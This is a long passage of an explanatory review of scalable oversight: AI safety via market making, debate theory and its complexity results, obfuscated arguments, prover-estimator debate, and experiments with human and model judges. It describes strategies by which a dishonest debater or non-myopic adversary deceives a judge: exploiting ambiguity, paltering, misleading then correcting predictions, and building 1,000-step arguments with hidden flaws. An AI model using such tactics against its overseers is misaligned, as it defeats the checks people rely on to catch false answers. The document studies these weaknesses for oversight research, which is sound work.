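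The same review describes a 2012 experiment by Slamka and colleagues with 78 participants. Three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions. The review also mentions that the organisers of the Many Labs 2 markets paid traders at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The prices were right 75% of the time and nobody objected, but the traders had expected real replications to settle their bets. None of these tests included a determined manipulator with a stake in the answer, so they are weak evidence of how such markets would work for oversight.

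### AI safety via market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* proposes using two models. The market maker predicts a human judge's final opinion, and the adversary is rewarded for arguments that change that prediction.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe and the judge is an engineer. The market maker starts by predicting a 70% chance that the engineer will say yes. The adversary argues that the steel will crack within ten years, and the prediction falls to 20%. The adversary then points out that this argument assumed the wrong grade of steel, and the prediction rises to 85%. The exchange continues until no argument moves the prediction much. The engineer then reads everything and gives a final opinion. Training rewards the market maker at every step for how well it predicted that opinion. The developers then discard the adversary and keep the market maker,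 which should now predict 85% before seeing any arguments.

A misleading argument has no lasting effect if there is a convincing reply to it, because the market maker learns to expect the reply. Hubinger argues that this method should be at least as good as debate, since the market maker has to anticipate every persuasive argument, not just those for the two most convincing answers. He also accepts that it shares a weakness with debate. If the engineer finds a false argument more convincing than any reply, the market maker learns to give the false answer.

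The adversary must also care only about its next argument, a property Hubinger calls myopia. Suppose the prediction is 50% and the honest argument would raise it to 90%. An adversary that planned ahead could first mislead the market maker into predicting 10% and then correct it to 90%, moving the prediction by a total of 120 points instead of 40. Hubinger proposes checking for such planning with the market maker and tools that inspect the models' internal workings. He thinks this would be easier than checking whether a debater plans beyond the current debate, but developers would still need reliable inspection tools.

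A commenter on the proposal objected that in market making the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas in debate the judge only has to decide which side is right about one disputed step. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. Two debaters can repeatedly narrow their disagreement to half of the remaining list, reaching a single number in ten steps. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's claim about the total of half the list, and so needs about 1,000 additions.

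Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the market maker's own predictions for each half, leaving the judge to check one addition. This works if the market maker has already learned the easier questions. Otherwise its errors can support each other. For example, it might predict that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8, and each prediction would support the other. In arithmetic it is obvious which questions are simpler, so training can start with those, but it is much less obvious which simpler questions should come before one like whether a drug is safe.

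The commenter also doubted that training would converge on the truth. The adversary would get no reward if the market maker gave the right answer immediately, but it could keep moving the prediction by revealing its evidence in small random pieces. Hubinger again appealed to myopia, since a properly myopic adversary would not withhold evidence to influence how the market maker learns. The proposal therefore depends heavily on myopia, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

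Experiments have so far tested only parts of AI safety via market making. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that existing models could play both roles, market maker and adversary, but did not train them or measure whether the method works. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy with 16 models on five sets of factual, commonsense and ethical questions. The same model played both roles, and the market maker could revise its answer up to nine times.

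Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen3 models, depending on the question set. For the GPT models, the average change ranged from a 1-point drop to a 2.7-point gain. One of the larger GPT models, gpt-oss-120b, became less accurate on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting accuracy.

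These gains may have little to do with markets. The baseline was the model's first answer, so some of the improvement could come from having more chances to think. The market maker also gave its own opinion instead of predicting a separate judge's, and neither model received training, so the experiment left out the incentives that are supposed to make the method work. Gho and colleagues assumed both models acted in good faith and did not test deceptive ones.

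A better test would measure how much more reward a model gets for defending a true answer than a false one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) provides such a test. If a judge gives 80% credence to a model defending the truth and 60% to the same model defending a falsehood, the score is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or 0.29. A method that rewarded both equally would score zero. The paper lists market making among the proposed methods, but its experiment covered only debate, consultancy and simpler baselines.

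## Human debates and arguments too long to check

In debate, unlike in market making, the judge settles only one small part of the question, and in theory can still learn a surprising amount. But when researchers had people debate hard physics questions, dishonest debaters found a strategy that no rule change has fully blocked.

### One path through the argument

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't count them all. Alice lies and gives a total that is one too high. She must also say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests it. The judge has done 30 additions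 and one test, and a range a thousand times as large would take only ten more rounds.

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show why a debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous. The judge sees only one path through a billion numbers, which one debater, Bob, chose because it was most likely to expose a lie by the other, Alice. If she had told the truth, every path would have ended in her favour.

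In their formal version of the result, a fast judge with a single adviser can settle questions whose answers have a proof short enough to check, a class called NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit.

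Irving and colleagues tested the idea on a very small scale in their experiment with the handwritten digits. When the players could reveal only four pixels, the classifier was 85.2% accurate, compared with 48.2% when it saw four random pixels.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count, which is nearly as hard as counting the primes himself. He can do this because the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice's claims must be precise enough that she can't reinterpret them later. The judge must get the last step right, and training must produce debaters who play close to perfectly. Irving and colleagues say the complexity results are only analogies.

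### Physics debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in all three roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (the level stays the same). The debaters understood the physics well, but the judges didn't. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

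The early debates weren't reliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team changed the rules whenever a dishonest strategy kept working, instead of running large statistical comparisons. Their work is therefore better evidence about which dishonest strategies succeed than about judges' accuracy, which later experiments measured.

At first the debaters wrote freely, and the dishonest ones evaded questions. One honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied. The opponent claimed not to understand what "varying" meant and asked an unrelated question. So the team made each side state a few short claims, which the other side could object to. One disputed claim then became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

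Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub it floats in overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub needn't overflow, because the air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air inside it, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the iceberg doesn't displace more. The debater could defend each step by choosing the meaning that made it true, and the honest side had 250 characters to explain this.

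The remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent taken from the moment the opponent made the statement. Because the copy has no record of the later debate, it can't tailor its answer to whichever half of the argument is now under attack. The liar must either stick to one meaning, which makes one half false, or give contradictory answers that the honest debater can show the judge. Developers can easily copy a language model, but for people, the team suggested bringing in a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate.

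Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list several smaller problems and the rules that dealt with them:

- Some debaters turned to paltering. The new rules let the opponent dispute whether a set of true claims supports the answer.
- A dishonest debater could return to the same question forever. Choosing the next topic now costs a small part of the debater's score.
- If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a liar who says 99.99% will look better than an honest debater 98% of the time. A logarithmic scoring rule fixes this. The honest debater loses 0.02 points in those cases but gains 5.3 in the other 2%, and so comes out ahead on average.

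### A thousand steps and one mistake

None of these rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that neither debater can find. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. One step is wrong, but she doesn't know which. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but he can't find the mistake either. If he contests one step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the wrong step. For a 95% chance of finding it, he and the judge would have to check 950 steps. Splitting the argument in half, as in the prime-counting game, doesn't help, because Bob can't tell which half contains the mistake.

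The judge can't just side with Bob, because a sound 1,000-step argument looks the same as the flawed one. A dishonest Bob could say that the sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checked would be correct, but so are nearly all the steps in the flawed argument. Human error makes the two even harder to tell apart. If the judge misjudges 1% of steps, a random step will fail the check about 1.1% of the time in the flawed argument and 1.0% in the sound one.

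Alice can build such an argument without knowing much. Suppose she has to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. She picks a statement that, as far as anyone in the debate knows, has a 50% chance of being true, such as "the soil is clay". She then claims that the soil is clay, and that if the soil is clay, the bridge is safe. Exactly one of these claims is false, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. She can then replace each claim with two more, using a new statement that also has a 50% chance of being true, such as "the steel is Swedish". For example, she replaces the claim that the soil is clay with two claims. The first is that if the steel is Swedish, the soil is clay. The second is that if the first claim is true, the soil is clay. If the soil is clay, both are true, and if it isn't, exactly one is false. The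 same holds for any claim she splits this way, so each round doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims and doesn't know which one is false.

Cross-examination doesn't help here. It can catch a debater who knows where the weak point is, because she has to hide it and her copies may give conflicting answers. But Alice sincerely thinks each step is probably right, so all her copies give the same answers. Bob also wouldn't know which of the 1,000 steps to ask about.

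This is a counterexample to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments were also long and complicated. Two of them already had about 30 statements each when they were less than half written, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident of a single statement to favour the honest side.

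An honest debater might persuade the judge that the opponent is using a suspicious kind of argument. This could work in obvious cases, such as a claim that a 617-digit number has no factors below some point and none above it. Factors of such numbers are known to be hard to find, so nobody should be reassured when a debater fails to find one. But a physicist's suspicion may come from having solved hundreds of problems, and that experience is hard to convey in a debate. It is unclear how common unfindable mistakes are, because the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

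Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions whose full argument is short enough for the debaters to write out and check. Debate could then settle far fewer questions than the theory's PSPACE result suggests.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply accepts this limit and tries to reduce the human work needed. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs little more computing power than solving the problem would take. The number of human judgements stays fixed, however long the problem is. For example, a person could help train a contract-writing model by reading a few sentences of each contract. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also used the proof assistant Lean to check their main theorem, which covers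 fuzzy, unpredictable human judgements.

Alice has to write out every step in a form that a person could judge. Bob can then go through all 1,000 steps, find the wrong one and show only that step to the judge. This works in the example, but many real arguments would be far too long to write out. An expert may quickly recognise an answer using concepts that took years to learn, while an explanation that a layperson could check throughout might run to millions of steps.

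### Betting on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids writing everything out by changing what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the next round is about that part. She earns rewards for correctly pointing out Bob's errors, and she also earns more the more likely Bob thinks her original answer is.

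In the 1,000-step example, Alice splits her argument into ten blocks of 100 steps. Bob doesn't know which block contains the mistake, so he gives each a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks one and splits it into ten blocks of ten steps, which Bob puts at 99% each. In the last round he puts each single step at 99.9%, and the judge checks the one Alice picks. If she says Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average she earns nothing. Bob gave her conclusion no chance of being true, so she gets nothing for that either, and he wins without finding the mistake.

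A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates for a sound argument, and an honest Alice could then show only that he was wrong by 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the honest argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If 1,000 steps must all hold, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step can add up to a conclusion that is certain to be wrong.

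Random checks can work much better on arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim is true if most of 600 studies support it, and Alice says 400 do. If the claim is false, at least 100 of those 400 must be wrong, so a randomly chosen one has at least a one in four chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4. Ten random checks would find an error about 94% of the time, compared with 1% for ten checks of the 1,000-step argument.

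An argument can be stable without being robust. If its conclusion rests entirely on one claim, ρ is 1, the best possible value, because Bob knows exactly where to look for a mistake. An argument is unstable when a single fatal mistake could be in any of many places.

An unstable argument doesn't make the method unsafe, because an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average. But a true claim loses if Alice can support it only with an unstable argument. Developers could tolerate a higher ρ, but this would shrink the difference in reward between telling the truth and lying, so training would need many more debates to detect that difference.

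The method has other drawbacks. It guarantees correct answers on average, not on every question. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so developers would have to keep retraining him as she changes. He gives numbers instead of counterarguments, and the theoretical limit on his computing effort grows about eightfold with each extra part per round, or about a billionfold for the ten parts in the example. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers found and fixed by changing the definition of stability. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post about the method (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

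A newer method removes some of these drawbacks. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob wins immediately if he shows that Alice's argument is too unstable. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. Honesty is then the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements if each claim had 99 parts.

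Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions, so better debate rules alone won't solve the problem of unstable arguments. For the 1,000-step argument, Bob and the judge would together need on the order of 1,000 judgements under any rules.

Removing the opponent doesn't avoid the problem either. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and propose having the judge question a single model and spot-check its work. But for ordinary human judgements, their method also requires a conclusion that survives a small fraction of wrong answers. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question. This helps with careless answers but wouldn't fix the 1,000-step argument. If five people judged each step, three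 wrong answers out of 5,000 would still overturn the conclusion if they were about the same step. Separate arguments for the conclusion would help more. If Alice had ten independent arguments of 100 steps each and the conclusion were false, all ten would contain a mistake, and a random check would find one at least 1% of the time.

### How little the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, so how much the judge has to check also matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no values) a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

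Suppose Alice writes out a computation with a million simple steps, each combining two bits into one. Bob names a step that he says is wrong. Naming one step in a million takes 20 bits, and the judge then reads three more, the step's two inputs and its result. A computation with a billion steps would need only ten more bits. The paper proves that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every part of the question, the judge can't get by with many fewer bits, even by checking at random.

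These results again assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which step to name. In the 1,000-step example, the judge would have little to read if Bob could find the mistake, but he can't. Counting bits also doesn't measure effort, since one yes-or-no judgement could take an expert a week. The researchers leave open whether debates between real language models need as little checking as the theory predicts.

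### Testing whether real questions are stable

Nobody yet knows how many of the questions that matter for oversight have stable arguments. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in empirical science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, but their support for this is a hypothetical example about drug studies, not measurements. The physics debates are evidence against this expectation, since even the honest arguments depended on many separate statements.

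A convincing test would start with a sample of questions that overseers want to ask, rather than questions chosen to suit the method. Experts or models would break each answer into claims that a person could judge, and researchers would calculate ρ at every level. One stable breakdown per question is enough, so failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists.

A low ρ wouldn't be enough. The parts also have to support the conclusion, and 400 favourable studies out of 600 show little if journals rejected most of the unfavourable ones. The model arguing for the truth must also be able to determine whether each part is true. The best evidence would come from training debaters on questions with known answers that the judge couldn't check directly. The theory predicts how much reward an honest prover should earn if it has stable arguments that it understands. If provers earned that much and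 answered correctly, this would be good evidence that the condition holds for questions of that kind. A lower reward would be harder to interpret, because the training might have failed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the unstable arguments will mostly be mathematical, in which case a program such as Lean could check them and debate could handle the rest. But many questions don't separate cleanly into mathematical and other parts. The safety of a bridge, for example, may depend on a long calculation and on measurements of the soil. Lean could check the calculation, and engineers could repeat the measurements, but someone would still have to judge whether the calculation describes the bridge they are going to build.

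## AI debates decided by people and weaker models

The theorems about debate assume near-perfect debaters and a judge who gets the last step right. Since 2022, researchers have tested real debaters and judges on questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. Debate has usually helped when the debaters knew something the judge didn't and the judge could check at least part of what they said. Otherwise it has often made no difference and has sometimes made judges less accurate.

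### Debates about a hidden story

The first experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one and two turns, and neither helped people answer the questions. Results improved in later experiments that hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people who could read the story argue for different answers, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Two of the researchers judged 36 of the debates and got every one right, so careful judges can probably do better than 84%.

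Akbir Khan and colleagues then used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered correctly up to 88% of the time, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Making a chatbot more persuasive when it has no opponent tends to make its claims less accurate, so the opponent seems to matter a lot.

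Hiding the story from the judge favours debate because a quotation can settle the question. Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turned back. The liar says the captain feared a mutiny, and quotes the crew grumbling about one. The honest debater quotes the next line, in which the captain laughs at the grumbling and turns back because of a fever on board. The judge knows that both lines come from the story because the experimenters' software verifies quotations. Like the furnace seller's certificate, a quotation cannot be forged, and the opponent can supply whatever the first speaker left out.

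The judge therefore needs to read little of the story. Human debaters revealed 3.5% of it on average, which would be 175 words of a 5,000-word story. Human consultants revealed 5.8%, yet their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues also tried AI debaters and consultants, but these offered few new quotations per round, and judges complained that it was hard to get more from them.

After debates, judges were also better at knowing when they might be wrong. Michael and colleagues found that the average gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy was smallest in human debates, at 0.11. When judges were less than 90% confident, they tended to be too cautious after a debate and too confident after a consultancy. Above 90%, they were overconfident after both. Khan and colleagues found that their 21 human judges differed less in accuracy when judging debates than when judging consultancies.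 The judges differed mainly in how well they coped with a consultant defending a wrong answer.

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge has the same information as the debaters, which suggests that much of that advantage comes from finding evidence rather than from testing arguments. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate under this condition on mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. Accuracy could fall if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

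Quoting a line from a proof helps a judge less than quoting from a hidden story, because the judge has already seen the line and needs to know whether it is right. Some oversight questions resemble the hidden story. For example, a model that has read 10,000 pages of a company's records could quote them to an auditor who has read none. But the story experiments are a poor guide to cases where a judge could read everything and still not understand it.

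### Judges who already hold an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a topic where judges already had opinions, which is a harder case than an unfamiliar story. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. They judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, using relevant sources, and judges could question them. In the consultancies, a single copy defended a verdict that was right about half the time. Each method had 448 sessions. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

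| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its 10-point lead over consultancy came mostly from the judges with mainstream views, who became less accurate after talking to a consultant. Among sceptical judges, the lead was under 5 points and not statistically significant.

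Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

Whether debate beats consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown implies that judges were right in 84% of consultancies where the consultant defended the right answer and 37% of those where it defended the wrong one. After a debate, they were right 70% of the time. On these figures, consultancy would have beaten debate if the consultant had defended the right answer more than about 70% of the time. (Judges who knew their consultant was usually right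 would presumably trust it more, which would change the 84% and 37% figures.) Debate protects judges from a consultant that is wrong, but it makes them less accurate when the consultant is right, because they also hear a capable opponent argue for the wrong answer.

The same breakdown gives a rough measure of the truth advantage when a consultant argues unopposed. Consultants defending the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who started out wrong, while those defending the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the judges who started out right. Some of that gap may arise because judges who started out right had good reasons for their answer and were harder to persuade.

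Model judges did about as well as people. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of debates correctly, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants and told the debaters about them. But GPT-4o was judging copies of itself, so this doesn't test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B is a fairer test, and it was right 70.7% of the time, 19 points more than with a consultant. Rahman and colleagues also ran model judges on climate claims to see whether their findings carried over to another subject.

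In experiments like this one, a debater may have to defend an answer it would otherwise call false. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates on opinion questions, models were less persuasive when they argued against their own views, but another model rated those arguments more highly. If the same thing happens on factual questions, a judge might pick the false side more often when asked which side argued better than when asked which answer is true, so an overseer should choose the judge's question carefully.

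### A larger test with people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with human judges. It involved 507 people and covered ten scientific and technological developments that many of them hadn't followed, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements about a narrow question, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words. Participants had agreed not to look anything up.

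One debate concerned US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The debater with the true answer said that the US had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory, which kept Concorde off profitable routes. Its opponent denied that anybody had built a reliable supersonic airliner and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had heard of Concorde could easily reject this, but other judges had to choose between two confident assertions without a verified quotation to help them.

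Among the 92 people who judged debates alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, meaning two fewer people were correct.

The final figure for debate, 53 correct answers out of 92, isn't impressive in itself. Judges tossing coins would have got 46 right on average, with a standard error of 4.8, so 53 is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. Coin-tossers would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

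The improvement is harder to attribute to luck, since 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. But these judges began below chance, so their accuracy would also have risen, to about 50%, if the debate had confused them all into guessing. The best evidence against this explanation comes from the 47 judges who began with a correct belief about the general topic. Guessing should have lowered their accuracy towards 50%, but it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, though that means only four more judges were right.

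Two other groups in the study also read debates and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone, so pooling all three groups gives a better estimate. The published percentages imply that 157 of the 324 people were right before the debate (48.5%) and 190 were right afterwards (58.6%). The second figure is about three standard errors above chance. Debate therefore probably helped people with these questions, but by about 10 points instead of 16.

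The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker. Even with all 324 debate judges included, debate led by about 10 points in final accuracy, which is only 1.6 standard errors because so few people judged consultancies. Rahman and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this comparison.

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debates, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and it helped predict which judges were right. In a pooled sample, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% of the time for all judges. Only 28% of judges were that confident, so an overseer who accepted only confident verdicts would have to settle most questions some other way.

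Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same development. After the debate about supersonic policy, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the debated question. That is only about 1.6 standard errors above chance, but if the result holds up, judges learned something about the subject and weren't just picking the better speaker.

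Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them, and some are debatable. For instance, they count it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs.

### Votes and panels

Combining several people's verdicts gave the highest accuracy. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the human judges into 72 groups of three, where the members of each group had read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote. The vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

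The researchers formed these groups after collecting the data, so the members never met. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 63% of the time, which is about what voting achieved here. The further gain from weighting votes by confidence comes from just two of the 72 groups, so it could easily be luck.

Talking about a debate in small groups for three to ten minutes did not make the 127 participants more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by 5 points. In groups solving the four-card problem, a correct member can prove the answer to the others, but someone who has only read two AI systems contradicting each other about Concorde has no such proof.

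Debate often made model judges less accurate, so in this respect they were less reliable than people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models that judged the same debates.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
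| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could raise their accuracy only a little and could still lower it. The people in the study started near 50% accuracy.

The three small models at the bottom instead favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, which exposes this bias. An overseer could do the same and discard any verdict that changes with the order.

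To study model judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false view of the general topic, such as the false view that nobody can capture an image of a black hole. Debate rarely overcame a false view. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when the model held a false view, and raised it from 91.4% to 93.4% when the model held a true one. Among models given a false view, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models may have been role-playing instead of weighing the arguments, because the researchers instructed them both to keep to an assigned perspective and to revise it if given strong enough reasons.

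Carro and colleagues used the same method to choose the majority view on panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Each panel decided by majority vote after the debate. The vote was right 95% of the time when two of the three judges started with the true view, and 12% of the time when two started with the false view. The two panels differed only in the instructions to one judge, so the judges' starting views affected the result far more than the debaters' arguments did.

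Letting the copies talk to each other didn't solve this. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Requiring consensus even lowered the accuracy of panels that started with a majority holding the true view, from 92.6% after the debate to 81.9%. Judges in the minority changed their answers somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong, but that difference could be due to chance.

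Panels that mixed different models did better than panels of identical copies. In mixed panels of seven, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven identical copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different personal background, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change final accuracy in any design.

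### A critic worth listening to

Debate has helped in some experiments so far and not in others, and the experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tried to find out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge that saw the whole problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one.

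They also changed the roles so that one copy of the stronger model, the proposer, gave its own answer and defended it. A second copy, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree. The judge then said whether the answer was correct. The consultancies had no critic, but the proposer still defended an answer it had chosen. This avoids assigning a consultant the wrong answer half the time, a practice that can make debate look better by comparison.

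Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy can be high even for a judge who makes no effort to find errors. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but catches no errors. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 for wrong answers is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's rejections that were correct and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected, so it is low if either share is low. The F1 for right answers is calculated the same way from the judge's approvals.

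Suppose 70 answers are right and 30 are wrong. A judge who approves all of them gets an F1 score of 82% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 41%. A judge who approves 60 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones gets 86% and 67%, for a macro-F1 of 76%. The second judge's macro-F1 is 35 points higher, although its accuracy is only 10 points higher.

The next table shows how many points of macro-F1 debate added over consultancy. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of just summarising what the speakers had written. The second measure covers only cases where the judge's verdict was correct.

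| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks (consultancy) | Judge checks (debate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

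Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing was only 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. A reader of their post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, asked why they used macro-F1, since a guessing judge's score can depend on how often it says "correct". The team recalculated the results with a measure on which guessing always scores zero, and debate's gains were still significant in the first three pairings and in two newer ones that used mathematics problems. In plain accuracy, the gain for the Gemini pairing was 10.8 points.

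Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The first was that the critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the answer. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge. The critic was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough.

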